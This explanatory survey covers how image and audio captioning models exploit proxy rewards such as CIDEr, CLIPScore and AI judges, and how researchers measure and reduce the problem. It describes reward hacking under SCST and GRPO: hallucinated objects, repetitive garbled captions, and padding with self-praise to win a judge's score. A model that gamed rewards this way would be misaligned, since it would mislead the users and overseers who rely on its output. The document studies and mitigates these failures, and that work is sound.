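Generic captions are usually correct, but other captions mention things that are not in the picture, an error called object hallucination. *Object Hallucination in Image Captioning* (Rohrbach, Hendricks and colleagues, 2018) compared five captioning networks before and after SCST. Three hallucinated objects more often afterwards, one equally often, and one slightly less often. Other groups tested newer models, and most of these also hallucinated more after SCST, though the increase on COCO pictures was usually small.

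### Counting invented objects

Rohrbach and colleagues devised CHAIR (Caption Hallucination Assessment with Image Relevance), which consists of two measures:

CHAIRi = invented objects / all objects mentioned

CHAIRs = captions with at least one invented object / all captions

A program finds the objects in a caption by matching the words against a list of synonyms for the 80 object categories labelled in COCO, so "player" counts as a person. CHAIR counts an object as present if COCO's annotators outlined it in the picture or a reference caption mentions it. It needs both sources because the annotators outlined dining tables but not coffee tables, which caption writers also call tables, and the writers left out many objects that are plainly visible.

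In one of the paper's examples, the model Neural Baby Talk captioned a picture of a woman on the phone "A woman talking on a cell phone while sitting on a bench", but there is no bench. One of the three objects in the caption (a person, a phone and a bench) is invented, so its CHAIRi is 1/3. Its CHAIRs is 1, because the only caption contains an invented object. If we add a second caption, "A woman is talking on a cell phone", CHAIRi for the pair falls to 1/5 and CHAIRs to 1/2.

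### Five networks before and after SCST

Rohrbach and colleagues tested the networks on 5,000 COCO pictures, using beam search to generate the captions. LRCN and FC receive each picture as a single list of numbers. The other three use attention, and TopDown-BB attends to boxes that an object detector draws around likely objects.

| Network | CIDEr, cross-entropy | CIDEr, SCST | CHAIRs, cross-entropy | CHAIRs, SCST | CHAIRi, cross-entropy | CHAIRi, SCST |
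|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| LRCN | 90.8 | 93.0 | 17.7% | 17.7% | 12.6% | 12.9% |
| FC | 95.8 | 103.9 | 15.4% | 14.4% | 11.0% | 10.1% |
| Att2In | 102.0 | 106.7 | 10.8% | 12.2% | 7.9% | 8.4% |
| TopDown | 107.6 | 117.2 | 8.4% | 13.6% | 6.1% | 8.8% |
| TopDown-BB | 113.7 | 120.6 | 8.3% | 10.4% | 5.9% | 6.9% |

CIDEr rose in all five networks, so it did not distinguish the ones that had started to invent more objects. With 5,000 pictures, a difference of up to about one percentage point in CHAIRs could easily be due to chance. FC's improvement falls within that range, but the increases in TopDown and TopDown-BB are larger.

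TopDown's CHAIRi rose by almost half after SCST, so each object it mentioned was more likely to be absent from the image. If SCST had only led the models to mention more objects, CHAIRs would have risen because each caption had more chances to be wrong, but CHAIRi would have stayed about the same.

The effect of SCST on hallucination also depended on the decoding method. Beam search reduced hallucination in every cross-entropy model but sometimes increased it after SCST. With beam search, the share of Att2In's captions that contained an invented object was 10.8% after cross-entropy training and 12.2% after SCST. With greedy decoding, the SCST model's share was 10.8%, which was lower than the cross-entropy model's share.

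### Why a wrong guess costs little

Rohrbach and colleagues suggested that CIDEr doesn't penalise invented objects enough. The caption with the invented bench scored 0.87 on CIDEr, while the correct one without it scored 0.54. The extra phrase probably raised the score because word sequences such as "sitting on a" can match the references even if the noun after them is wrong. SPICE also scored the caption with the bench higher, by 0.22 to 0.13, but METEOR scored the correct one slightly higher. Neural Baby Talk had been trained with cross-entropy only, so the example shows how lenient CIDEr can be but doesn't show the effect of SCST.

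In the earlier example of the dog on the beach, adding the right object raised the score for word pairs nearly four times as much as adding a wrong one lowered it, with the end marker counted. Guessing an object therefore gives a higher expected score than stopping at "beach" if the model has more than about a one-in-five chance of being right.

CIDEr doesn't use the image, so mentioning an object that is there but that no human writer mentioned lowers a caption's score as much as mentioning one that isn't there. Captions therefore earn a higher reward for including whatever people usually mention in such a scene, much as RLHF can reward an answer that is convincing but false.

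The invented objects were mostly of this predictable kind. Furniture made up between 20% and 50% of them, depending on the model, and the most common in nearly every model was a dining table, often after "sitting" or "on top of". On average, an invented object was the sixth word of a nine-word caption, late enough for the earlier words to suggest what comes next. For a plate of food, one model wrote "broccoli and a fork". The image had no fork, but "fork" was the first choice of a language model given only the preceding words. When Rohrbach and colleagues removed parts of TopDown one at a time, the versions that hallucinated more tended to make errors that such a language model would predict. They did not report the same analysis before and after SCST, so their results don't show whether SCST made models rely more on the preceding words.

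They also tested the metrics by preventing TopDown from naming any COCO object that was not in the picture. Each restricted caption was identical to the ordinary one up to the first such object. For one picture without a cat, the ordinary model wrote "A cat is sitting on a bed in a room", which scored 69.7 on CIDEr. The restricted model wrote "A bed with a blanket and a pillow on it", which scored 52.5. SPICE scored the restricted caption higher, at 23.5 compared with 12.1.

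Across whole sets of captions, CIDEr scores correlated weakly with the absence of invented objects, at 0.26 for FC's captions and 0.19 for TopDown's. The correlations for SPICE were slightly higher, at 0.32 and 0.22. With correlations this weak, a model could easily raise its score while inventing more objects.

### FC, LRCN and the adversarial model

FC and LRCN didn't get worse, possibly because training on CIDEr has two opposing effects. It rewards guessing at details, but it also rewards naming the main objects correctly, since an error there loses many matches. Before CIDEr training, FC and LRCN invented an object in about one caption in six, so they had more such errors to correct. This explanation fits the finding by Luo and colleagues that CIDEr training raised their model's SPICE score for objects. But nobody has measured the two effects separately, and with only five networks, other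 explanations are possible.

Better information about the image may also limit the damage. TopDown and TopDown-BB started with nearly the same CHAIRs score, but the score rose by 5.2 points for TopDown and by 2.1 for TopDown-BB, which received the detector's boxes. But the two models came from different code, so the boxes may not be the only reason for the gap.

Rohrbach and colleagues also evaluated a model trained adversarially, against a second network that learns to distinguish its captions from human ones. It had a lower CIDEr score than a cross-entropy model with the same image network (79.3 against 100.4), but also a lower CHAIRs (8.2% against 10.7%). An earlier human evaluation had found the two models' captions to be of similar quality. Rohrbach and colleagues reasoned that people rarely mention objects that aren't there, so an invented object makes a machine's caption easier for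 the second network to distinguish. This supports the idea that hallucination depends on what the reward penalises. But it is a single comparison, and the adversarial model also had a lower SPICE score (16.6 against 18.7), so it may have made fewer errors partly by describing less.

### Later models and unfamiliar pictures

*Let there be a clock on the beach* (Biten, Gomez and Karatzas, 2021) repeated the comparison using greedy decoding and two attention models, UpDown (the same design as TopDown-BB) and the newer AoANet. *Plausible May Not Be Faithful* (Dai, Liu and colleagues, 2022) tested models that were pretrained on millions of pictures and texts and then trained on COCO. It also tested two of these models on pictures from NoCaps, a dataset with many kinds of object that COCO doesn't label.

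| Network | Pictures | CIDEr, cross-entropy | CIDEr, SCST | CHAIRs, cross-entropy | CHAIRs, SCST |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| UpDown | COCO | 108.4 | 121.5 | 10.1% | 11.9% |
| AoANet | COCO | 111.0 | 127.2 | 9.1% | 9.6% |
| OSCAR Base | COCO | 117.6 | 134.2 | 13.0% | 13.5% |
| VinVL Base | COCO | 129.3 | 140.4 | 10.0% | 10.9% |
| VinVL Large | COCO | 130.8 | 140.9 | 10.5% | 10.6% |
| OFA Large | COCO | 140.5 | 149.5 | 8.9% | 8.1% |
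| VinVL Base | NoCaps | 83.1 | 87.5 | 21.2% | 32.1% |
| OFA Large | NoCaps | 103.2 | 113.1 | 10.2% | 12.4% |

The increase in UpDown shows that beam search did not cause the whole effect. The other changes on COCO are small enough to be due to chance, although four of the five are increases. Biten and colleagues stated without qualification that SCST makes models hallucinate more, but the results they cited include FC, whose hallucination rate fell.

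The NoCaps results are more worrying because, after SCST, VinVL Base invented an object in almost a third of its captions for unfamiliar pictures, up from about a fifth, even though its CIDEr score rose. OFA Large had improved slightly on COCO but got worse on NoCaps. Dai and colleagues thought that SCST makes models more likely to add uncertain details. Before SCST, VinVL Base correctly mentioned the face painted on a green bin, but afterwards it wrote that the bin had "a picture of a dog on it". Adding uncertain details does more harm on unfamiliar pictures because the details are more often wrong.

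### Giving the model a list of objects

Biten and colleagues tried to reduce hallucination by adding the names of the objects in the picture to the model's visual input. The names came from COCO's own labels during training and from an automatic detector during testing.

| Network | Labels in testing | CHAIRs, cross-entropy | CHAIRs, SCST | CIDEr, SCST |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| UpDown | none | 10.1% | 11.9% | 121.5 |
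| UpDown | from a detector | 6.4% | 5.9% | 124.7 |
| UpDown | correct | 4.5% | 3.5% | 125.9 |
| AoANet | none | 9.1% | 9.6% | 127.2 |
| AoANet | from a detector | 7.1% | 7.8% | 119.6 |
| AoANet | correct | 4.4% | 4.3% | 121.3 |

With the detector's labels, the SCST version of UpDown mentioned objects that weren't in the image in half as many captions as before, and its CIDEr rose. AoANet improved less and lost 7.6 CIDEr points. Its CHAIRs still rose slightly after SCST, but with correct labels neither network got worse. These results are consistent with SCST doing the most harm when a model lacks reliable information about what is in the picture.

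Biten and colleagues then tried to reduce the models' reliance on which objects usually appear together, such as a beach and a surfboard. In some training captions, they replaced one object with another and changed its label to match, so that "a person is playing with a dog" might become "a fork is playing with a dog". The version that favoured the rarest pairings and updated its counts as it went reduced CHAIRs from 7.8% to 7.0% for the SCST version of AoANet, but only from 5.9% to 5.8% for UpDown.

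The labels come from the same 80 categories that CHAIR counts, so these experiments test the remedy where it is most likely to work. They do not show whether the models also stopped mentioning absent objects from other categories.

### Objects that CHAIR cannot see

Those 80 categories leave out many everyday things. Ben-Kish, Yanuka and colleagues (2023), in *Mitigating Open-Vocabulary Caption Hallucinations*, point out that CHAIR does not count an invented guitar or shoe as an error. It also counts a duck as correct when the image shows a goose, because its synonym list treats both as birds. They checked several hundred of CHAIR's decisions by hand for each of four captioning models. CHAIR's balanced accuracy, which gives real and invented objects equal weight, was between 77% and 90%.

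*ALOHa* (Petryk, Chan and colleagues, 2024) compared CHAIR with a new measure that uses a language model to find the objects in a caption. In faulty COCO captions whose errors had been marked by experts, CHAIR identified a real error in 6.7% of captions and the new measure did so in 20.3%. Some of the errors were wrong verbs or relations, which CHAIR was not designed to find. In a test where every error was a swapped COCO object, CHAIR scored 79% and the new measure 40%. The increases after SCST are therefore probably real for the objects CHAIR covers, but the captions almost certainly contained more false statements than CHAIR counted, both before and after SCST.

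CHAIRs also depends on how many objects a caption mentions. If each object has an 8% chance of being invented, independently of the others, a caption with two objects has a 15% chance of containing an error and one with eight objects has a 49% chance. In *Evaluating Object Hallucination in Large Vision-Language Models*, Li, Du and colleagues (2023) asked LLaVA, a language model that accepts pictures, for "a short caption" and then for "a brief description". The average length rose from 64 to 91 words, and CHAIRs rose from 32.7% to 62.7%. *Metric-Driven Reinforcement Learning for Object Hallucination Reduction in LVLM-Based Image Captioning* (Nguyen, Yoon and colleagues, 2026) reports that InstructBLIP, a similar model, scored about 3% when prompted for a short caption and 61% when prompted for a detailed description. A model can lower its CHAIR score by mentioning fewer objects, as happened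 when Nguyen and colleagues used CHAIR as a reward.

Caption length matters less for the 2018 comparisons because all the captions were short. Rohrbach and colleagues found no obvious relation between a model's average caption length and its hallucination rate.

Rohrbach and colleagues also asked workers to rate captions for 500 pictures from 1 to 5. CIDEr's correlation with the ratings was 0.28, and adding a score for the absence of invented objects raised it to 0.32, so the errors that CHAIR counts matter to people. The rated captions included some from TopDown before and after SCST, but they published only the correlations, so their results don't show whether people thought SCST had made the captions worse overall.

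## Are learned image-text scores harder to exploit?

CIDEr doesn't use the picture. Since about 2021, researchers have also had reference-free scores, which a trained network computes from the picture and the caption alone. These scores turned out to be easier to exploit, although they had looked like safer rewards because they agree with human ratings better than CIDEr and SPICE do. When researchers trained captioning models on them with SCST, the scores rose and the captions filled up with repeated phrases. Several fixes have worked fairly well, and most of them bring human captions back into the training.

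### How CLIPScore works

The best-known reference-free score is CLIPScore. It relies on CLIP, a pair of networks that learned from 400 million pictures and the texts that accompanied them on the web. One network turns a picture into a list of numbers, v, and the other turns a caption into a list of the same length, c. The score is

CLIPScore = 2.5 × max(cos(c, v), 0)

where cos is the cosine similarity of the two lists. The factor of 2.5 only stretches the scale. Captioning models typically average between 0.7 and 0.9.

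*CLIPScore* (2021) introduced the score of the same name and found that, on several datasets, it correlated with human judgments more closely than existing metrics that use references. It did less well on news captions, which depend on knowledge not found in the picture. CLIPScore was also attractive as a reward because it needs no human captions, so a model could train on any picture, and because a true but unusual detail should raise the score.

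CLIP's score can miss garbled wording because of how the model was trained. For each batch of pictures and texts, training raised the similarity of the true pairs and lowered that of all other pairings. In a batch containing a dog on a beach, a bus and a kitchen, the words "dog" and "beach" are enough to match the first text to its picture, in any order and however often they occur. Training therefore rarely required CLIP to distinguish a well-formed caption from a garbled one about the same picture. Moratelli, Cornia and colleagues (2024), in *Fluent and Accurate Image Captioning with a Self-Trained Reward Model*, note that several analyses of CLIP reached the same conclusion, that it matches objects to pictures well but treats a caption much like an unordered bag of words.

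### Five scores as rewards

In *Cobra Effect in Reference-Free Image Captioning Metrics*, Ma, Wang and colleagues (2024) used SCST to look for flaws in such scores. They reasoned that a model trained on a flawed score would exploit the flaw and reveal it in its captions. The title refers to a story about colonial Delhi, where people began to breed cobras after the British authorities offered a bounty for dead ones.

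They trained a Transformer on COCO for 15 passes with cross-entropy and then 20 passes with SCST, using a different score as the reward in each run. BLIPScore uses CLIPScore's formula with a different network, BLIP. UMIC comes from a network that learned to distinguish human captions from artificial wrong ones. InfoMetIC and its variant InfoMetIC-plus also account for wrong words and parts of the picture that the caption leaves out.

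| Reward | Reward before SCST | Reward after SCST | CIDEr | BLEU-4 | METEOR |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (cross-entropy only) | – | – | 110.5 | 33.1 | 27.4 |
| UMIC | 66.5 | 74.0 | 35.0 | 14.8 | 24.8 |
| CLIPScore | 73.5 | 77.2 | 52.6 | 21.3 | 27.3 |
| BLIPScore | 45.1 | 47.0 | 68.4 | 20.8 | 26.9 |
| InfoMetIC | 40.3 | 46.3 | 47.5 | 19.7 | 26.9 |
| InfoMetIC-plus | 10.9 | 15.2 | 38.2 | 18.8 | 26.9 |

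All five rewards rose, while CIDEr fell by 38% to 68%. For a picture of a dog, the cross-entropy model wrote "a dog laying on a rug with a tennis ball". The model trained on CLIPScore began similarly but continued "on a rug with a white ball and white ball". For a green bus, the BLIPScore model's caption ended "a tree and a tree tree next the street next". Ma and colleagues write that nearly all the captions for the test pictures had such faults, though they did not count them. Many of the captions they printed are exactly 20 words long and none is longer, so the models probably stopped only because they reached a length limit.

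The fall in CIDEr overstates how much the captions got worse. The length penalty alone cuts a 20-word caption's CIDEr-D score by three quarters when the reference has ten words. METEOR, which penalizes padding only lightly, hardly changed for four of the five models.

To measure quality more directly, the researchers had GPT-4V, an AI model that accepts pictures, rate the captions for 5,000 test pictures from 0 to 1 on qualities such as coherence, relevance and fluency. The models trained on the five scores averaged 0.14 to 0.23 lower than the cross-entropy model. Judged quality had fallen while the proxy reward rose, which is the pattern of reward overoptimization. But the ratings cover only the start and end of SCST training, so the captions may have improved before getting worse.

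### Why agreement with people was not enough

As with SPICE, researchers had tested these scores against human ratings of existing captions. Most of those captions are readable, so their ratings depend largely on whether the caption fits its picture, which CLIP measures well. Researchers could not tell from these tests how a score would treat the barely readable captions that SCST produced.

Ma and colleagues built a test, Flaws Caption, that has five human captions and five flawed ones for each of 5,000 pictures. A score passes on a picture if it ranks a human caption first, which random choice would do half the time. BLIPScore passed on 58.4% of the pictures, CLIPScore on 55.2%, InfoMetIC-plus on 40.8%, InfoMetIC on 31.8% and UMIC on 31.3%. The last three did worse than chance, ranking a flawed caption above every human one for most pictures.

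Replacing a formula with a trained network did not prevent reward overoptimization, because a network also gives unreliable scores to captions unlike those it was trained on.

### Training the text encoder on grammar

Cho, Yoon and colleagues had encountered the same failure two years earlier in *Fine-grained Image Captioning with CLIP Reward* (2022). They wanted captions that mention the details COCO's writers leave out, so they used CLIPScore as the reward for SCST. For a picture of planes at an airport, their model's caption correctly mentioned fog but ended with "motion position area motionn".

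Their repair gives CLIP's text network a second task.

1. Take human captions and damage copies of them by repeating, removing, inserting, swapping or shuffling words at random.
2. Add a small network that reads CLIP's numbers for a caption and returns a grammar score between 0 and 1, the probability that the caption is undamaged.
3. Train this network and CLIP's text network together on the grammar task and on CLIP's original matching task, leaving the picture network unchanged.
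4. Train the captioning model on CLIPScore plus twice the grammar score.

Because the grammar score has a weight of two, a caption that completely fails the grammar check loses 2 points, far more than the roughly 0.10 gained by exploiting CLIPScore.

The retrieval accuracy in the table below comes from a CLIP model. The last column gives CIDEr on a separate set of 1,000 pictures, for which people wrote more detailed captions.

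| Reward | CIDEr | CLIPScore | Retrieval accuracy | CIDEr, detailed captions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (cross-entropy only) | 110.3 | 0.758 | 21.8% | 13.5 |
| CIDEr | 124.9 | 0.759 | 20.9% | 12.8 |
| CLIPScore | 11.2 | 0.860 | 42.5% | 13.9 |
| CIDEr + CLIPScore | 124.6 | 0.772 | 24.4% | 13.0 |
| CLIPScore + grammar | 71.0 | 0.793 | 35.8% | 19.3 |

Adding the grammar score raised CIDEr from 11.2 to 71.0 but removed about two thirds of the gain in CLIPScore. The model trained with it did best on the detailed captions, so part of its remaining deficit on COCO probably came from true details in its captions that the COCO references lack. Adding CIDEr to CLIPScore also prevented the collapse, but the resulting model behaved almost as if it had been trained on CIDEr alone.

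The retrieval figures are less convincing because CLIP was used for the reward and the test. Both the broken and the repaired model scored higher than human captions, which reached 29.5%.

Cho and colleagues also asked ten workers to compare captions for 50 pictures from outside COCO. The workers preferred the repaired model's caption to the CIDEr model's 51.0% of the time and the CIDEr model's 30.8% of the time, with the rest ties. The repaired model also led the cross-entropy model, 49.0% to 41.8%, but that lead could be due to chance, and the two were level on relations between objects. The paper's claim that people "strongly prefer" the new captions therefore holds against the CIDEr model but not against the cross-entropy model. The workers did not rate the unrepaired model, so we can't tell from this study how much the grammar score helped.

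### Retraining the score on captions that exploited it

Random damage may not resemble what a model does to raise its reward. Ma and colleagues instead used captions from a model that had learned to exploit the score through SCST. For each of the 113,287 training pictures, they paired one of these captions with a human caption, then retrained CLIP to give the human caption a high similarity to the picture and the model's caption a low one. As a control, they retrained another copy of CLIP on the human captions alone.

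| Score | Agreement with human ratings | Flaws Caption |
|---|---|---|
| CLIPScore | 53.5 | 55.2% |
| Retrained on human captions | 57.4 | 56.3% |
| Retrained on human captions and exploits | 56.3 | 96.6% |

Agreement here means the rank correlation between a score and experts' ratings of ordinary captions, multiplied by 100. By that measure, the control looks slightly better than the repaired score, but it is 40 points worse on captions that exploit the reward. Someone choosing a reward by its agreement with people would have wrongly chosen the control.

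A second round of SCST confirmed the difference. For a picture of a cutting board, the model trained on the control score wrote "wooden" eleven times in a row, while the model trained on the repaired score wrote "a wooden cutting board with some wooden utensils". On average, GPT-4V rated the repaired-score model 0.06 higher than the cross-entropy model and 0.09 higher than the control.

The 96.6% is weaker evidence than it looks, because the test contains the kind of flaw that the score had just been trained to recognise. The GPT-4V ratings are better evidence because they cover captions from a model that could have developed new flaws during training.

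Moratelli and colleagues developed a similar method, Self-Cap, and compared sources of bad examples. They collected captions from two models, one that had exploited CLIPScore and one that had exploited PAC-S, a version of CLIP trained further on cleaner captions. They also made bad captions by hand, imitating faults they had seen, such as sentences that stop early, a repeated last word or the same object mentioned twice. After SCST on the retrained score, CIDEr was 41.2 with the handmade examples and 81.4 with those from the two models. Adding the handmade examples to the models' captions lowered CIDEr to 60.4.

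Handmade damage is not always inferior. With the same image network, Cho and colleagues' separate grammar score gave nearly the same CIDEr as Self-Cap (71.0 against 72.0) and fewer repeated words per caption (1.5 against 2.7). Self-Cap needs no separate grammar score, but it did not remove all the repetition.

### Human captions as a guide

A repaired score is still fixed during training, so the model can still learn to exploit its remaining flaws. Chaffin, Kijak and Claveau (2024), in *Distinctive Image Captioning*, found one in the grammar method. CLIP gives high scores to stock phrases such as "in the background" and "in the foreground". These phrases are grammatical, so the grammar score does not penalise them, and the model overused them.

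Their remedy is a discriminator, a small network that learns to tell human captions from the model's. Like the learned reward for visual storytelling, it keeps training alongside the model, so the reward for an overused phrase drops. The discriminator also counters the loss of correct grammar that SCST can cause. When a well-written but generic caption scores below the baseline, SCST makes it less likely without indicating what should replace it, and the model may unlearn the grammar along with the generic content.

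Chaffin and colleagues also added human captions to the model's own samples, each weighted by its reward, so that the model always had some well-formed sentences to learn from. They used human captions to strengthen the baseline as well, so that a caption earned a high reward only if it matched its picture better than competing captions did, including human ones, and better than it matched similar pictures.

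| Training | CIDEr | Retrieval accuracy | Overlap between captions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cross-entropy | 109.0 | 17.1% | 70.5 |
| Weighted human captions only | 110.2 | 20.5% | 61.5 |
| SCST with grammar score | 41.2 | 31.8% | 80.7 |
| SCST with discriminator | 46.2 | 34.7% | 68.9 |
| Discriminator and stronger baseline | 76.1 | 35.2% | 58.0 |
| The same, plus weighted human captions | 86.2 | 33.8% | 57.6 |

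The last column measures how many word sequences the captions for different pictures share, so a lower number means more variety. Replacing the grammar score with the discriminator made the captions much more varied but raised CIDEr by only 5 points. The stronger baseline added 30 points. The researchers think it helped partly by shrinking the CLIP part of the reward, which gives the discriminator more influence.

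Training only on weighted human captions did not degrade the model's captions. The model never learned from its own samples, so it had no opportunity to exploit the reward, but its retrieval accuracy rose by only 3 points. The study used no human raters, and the same CLIP model supplied the reward and measured retrieval.

### DiCO

Instead of repairing the score, it is possible to limit how far the model moves in pursuit of it. Moratelli, Caffagni and colleagues (2024), in *Revisiting Image Captioning Training Paradigm via Direct CLIP-based Optimization*, call their version DiCO. It starts from the objective of RLHF with its KL penalty, where β is again the strength of the penalty and π₀ the starting model. For a picture I and a caption s, the model that maximises this objective has a known form:

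π(s | I) = π₀(s | I) exp(r(s, I)/β) / Z(I)

Here Z(I) is a constant for each picture that makes the probabilities sum to 1. Solving for the reward gives

r(s, I) = β log(π(s | I)/π₀(s | I)) + β log Z(I)

Nobody can compute Z(I), because it is a sum over all possible captions. But it is the same for every caption of a picture, so it cancels when the rewards of two captions are compared. DiCO therefore trains the model on comparisons.

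1. The model writes five captions for a picture using beam search.
2. CLIPScore or PAC-S scores them. The best is the winner, w, and the others are the losers, l₁ to l₄.
3. Each loser gets a weight γᵢ, which is larger the further it scored below the winner. The weights sum to 1.
4. Training lowers the loss −log σ(β log(π(w)/π₀(w)) − β Σᵢ γᵢ log(π(lᵢ)/π₀(lᵢ))).

The loss changes smoothly with the model's parameters, so ordinary gradient descent works and no policy gradient is needed. The loss also pushes the model less as the gap between the two log-ratios grows. For a given set of captions, its slope is proportional to 1 − σ(x), where x is the expression inside σ. This factor is 0.5 at the start, when x is 0. With β = 0.2, the value in the main experiments, it drops to 0.12 once the gap reaches 10. In SCST, the push depends only on the difference in reward, however far the model has already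 moved.

The two papers led by Moratelli used the same image encoder and captioning model, so their results can be compared in one table. The count of repeated words includes words such as "a", so even normal captions have one or two repeats.

| Training | CIDEr | CLIPScore | PAC-S | Repeated words per caption |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cross-entropy | 112.4 | 0.755 | 0.830 | 1.5 |
| SCST on CIDEr | 129.0 | 0.757 | 0.833 | 1.4 |
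| SCST on CLIPScore | 1.1 | 0.851 | 0.846 | 11.2 |
| SCST on PAC-S | 40.7 | 0.810 | 0.870 | 5.1 |
| SCST on the Self-Cap score | 81.4 | 0.800 | 0.861 | 2.6 |
| DiCO with CLIPScore | 81.7 | 0.825 | 0.858 | 1.9 |
| DiCO with PAC-S | 84.8 | 0.814 | 0.882 | 1.9 |

With CLIPScore as the reward, an automatic grammar check accepted 3.9% of the captions from SCST and 94.8% of those from DiCO. When the reward was PAC-S, DiCO reached a higher PAC-S than SCST, so its restraint did not lower the proxy reward in that case.

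For 1,000 COCO pictures, people judged whether DiCO's caption or another model's would be more helpful to someone who could not see the picture. Counting ties as half a win, they preferred DiCO to Cho and colleagues' CLIPScore model 89% of the time without the grammar score and 59% of the time with it. They preferred DiCO to the model trained with SCST on PAC-S only 55% of the time, although that model's captions were far more repetitive, so a repetitive caption can apparently still be useful.

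Moratelli and colleagues present the absence of reinforcement learning as an advantage of DiCO, but their experiments do not isolate its effect. DiCO also keeps the model close to its starting point, while the SCST runs had no KL penalty. Comparing DiCO with SCST plus a KL penalty would show which difference mattered. When CIDEr was the reward, the two methods had similar CIDEr scores, 144.2 for DiCO and 143.3 for SCST.

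### Rewards from human ratings

All these scores stand in for human judgment, and a few groups have trained captioning models on human judgments more directly. The earliest of these studies, *Reinforcing an Image Caption Generator Using Off-Line Human Feedback* (Seo, Sharma and colleagues, 2019), used people's ratings of individual captions as rewards. It computed the policy gradient mainly from those rated captions, not from new samples. This off-policy training limits reward hacking because no formula or network gives rewards to strange new sentences, but the model learns only from captions that somebody has already rated.

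The ratings helped even though there were several orders of magnitude fewer of them than training captions. A different group of raters found that the improvement carried over to new pictures, and it also appeared in a side-by-side comparison on several aspects of quality.

RLHF goes further and trains a reward model that can score any caption. Moratelli and colleagues considered this impractical for image captioning because too little preference data exists. Hegde, Mahfuz and colleagues (2025), in *Aligning Audio Captions with Human Preferences*, tried it for captioning sound recordings. Their reward model takes the numbers that CLAP, an audio counterpart of CLIP, computes for a recording and a caption, and returns a value between 0 and 1. They trained it on pairs of captions in which people had marked the better one, including about 2,400 pairs, drawn from public datasets, on which all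 four annotators agreed. They also added pairs in which one caption belonged to an unrelated recording, and then used the reward model for SCST.

In the first experiments, the captioning model exploited the reward mainly by writing longer captions. The researchers therefore subtracted a penalty from the reward of any caption longer than 13 words:

penalty = α × (1 − 13/L) × (L − 13)

where L is the caption's length and α is 0.4 for the public data. A 15-word caption loses 0.11 and a 20-word caption loses 0.98, nearly the whole range of the reward.

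The next table shows how often the new captions beat the original model's, first according to the reward model and then according to people. The difficult recordings were those the original model had described badly.

| Recordings | Reward model | People |
|---|---|---|
| Public dataset, ordinary | 51.8% | 48.0% |
| Public dataset, difficult | 59.1% | 53.9% |
| Company's own, ordinary | 64.5% | 53.4% |
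| Company's own, difficult | 69.9% | 59.1% |

People preferred the new captions in three of the four groups, but the reward model overestimated the improvement in all four, by 4 to 11 points. The overestimate was largest where its estimated gains were largest. On the ordinary public recordings, roughly doubling the number of preference pairs raised the share of human preferences for the new captions from 43.6% to 48.0%, which still left them slightly behind the old ones.

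### A challenge that changed its ranking score

Audio captioning adopted its metrics from image captioning. Its main yearly competition is part of DCASE, a series of challenges on recognising sounds. For some years the competition used SPIDEr, which combines CIDEr and SPICE, as its main score, but it later replaced the metrics taken from image captioning.

*Can Audio Captions Be Evaluated with Image Caption Metrics?* (2021) collected the first two sets of human comparisons of audio captions and found that the borrowed metrics agreed with them poorly. It proposed FENSE, which multiplies two parts. The first is the similarity in meaning between a caption and the references, as measured by a language model. The second is a penalty from a network that detects errors in fluency. *AVI-Bench* (2026), a recent benchmark for models that process sound and video, still uses FENSE and gives the formula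 as

FENSE = (1 − 0.9 D) × s

where s is the similarity to the closest reference and D is the estimated probability of a fluency error. A caption with a similarity of 0.60 keeps all of it if D is 0 but only 0.06 if D is 1.

The competition adopted the two parts one at a time. DCASE's *Automated Audio Captioning* (2023) ranked systems by SPIDEr-FL, which is SPIDEr with a penalty for detected fluency errors. DCASE's *Automated Audio Captioning* (2024) ranked them by FENSE and kept SPIDEr only for comparison.

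Neither set of rules gives a reason for the change. *ACES* (2024), a paper on evaluating audio captions, describes the detector as designed to find incomplete sentences and sentences with repeated or missing words. Reinforcement learning on captioning metrics also produces incomplete and repetitive sentences, so such training may have prompted the change. The penalty made little difference to the 2023 example system, which was trained with cross-entropy alone and scored 0.270 on SPIDEr and 0.261 on SPIDEr-FL.

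## What do captioning models trained in 2025 and 2026 exploit?

Recent captioning models write paragraphs instead of single sentences, and many are trained on scores from another AI model. Some have learned to pad their captions with irrelevant text and praise for the caption itself. In another case, the captions shrank during training to the single word "description". Rewards that test whether a caption helps answer questions about the picture have worked better, but they encourage a model to list every detail it can, including doubtful ones.

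### Why CIDEr no longer fits

Most of the new captioning models are large vision-language models, which are language models that also accept pictures. Researchers often use the captions these models write to train other vision-language models, so they want each caption to cover nearly everything in the picture, including any text and numbers.

CIDEr-D is poorly suited to such long captions. If two people describe the same picture in 150 and 170 words, the length penalty alone reduces the score of one description against the other by 99.6%. CIDEr is still used as a reward for one-sentence captions, as in Liang's 2025 experiments with GRPO. The five newer systems described below also use GRPO or a variant, but none uses CIDEr as the reward.

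GRPO usually divides the difference between a caption's reward and the average of its group by the group's standard deviation:

advantage of caption i = (rᵢ − average) / standard deviation

Suppose four captions score 0.80 and a fifth scores 0.81. The fifth gets an advantage of 2 and the others get −0.5, the same as if the fifth had scored 1 and the others 0. So when the captions in a group are about equally good, a judge's slight preference for longer text can affect training as much as a large difference in accuracy would.

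### Judges that favoured padding or brevity

In *CapRL*, Xing, Dong and colleagues (2025) used two different judges to train Qwen2.5-VL-3B, a small vision-language model. Each judge saw a picture and a caption and was asked to score, from 1 to 5, how fully, accurately and precisely the caption described the picture. The two judges received almost identical instructions.

One judge was UnifiedReward, a model trained to score pictures and text. When it supplied the reward, the average caption became shorter throughout training, until the captioning model wrote only ":description". Xing and colleagues blame UnifiedReward's training data, which included many short captions that mention only the main objects.

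The other judge was Qwen2.5-VL-3B itself. Under this judge, the captions became long and padded. One caption, for a bar chart of Republicans' views of Donald Trump, has ten numbered sections and gets several figures wrong, giving 51% for people aged 50 to 64 where the chart shows 92%. Two paragraphs of self-praise follow, which include the phrase "an excellent example of how to approach and describe an image". Xing and colleagues print examples of this self-praise but do not count how often it occurred.

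Nearly the same instructions produced opposite results, so their wording evidently did little to control what the judges rewarded. A bias towards length is also well known in RLHF.

### Questions as a reward

Xing and colleagues wanted a reward that depends less on a judge's preferences. Their method, CapRL, scores a caption by how well a reader who sees only the caption can answer questions about the picture.

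1. A large vision-language model writes five multiple-choice questions about each picture.
2. A smaller one tries every question four times with the picture and four times without it. Only questions that it usually gets right with the picture and usually gets wrong without it stay in the set. This left about 75,000 pictures.
3. The captioning model writes several captions for a picture without seeing the questions.
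4. A text-only language model reads each caption and answers questions drawn from the set, with the answer options in random order.
5. The share of correct answers is the caption's reward. GRPO, with a KL penalty, makes the better captions more likely.

Self-praise earns nothing under this reward, because it does not help anyone work out the colour of a frisbee.

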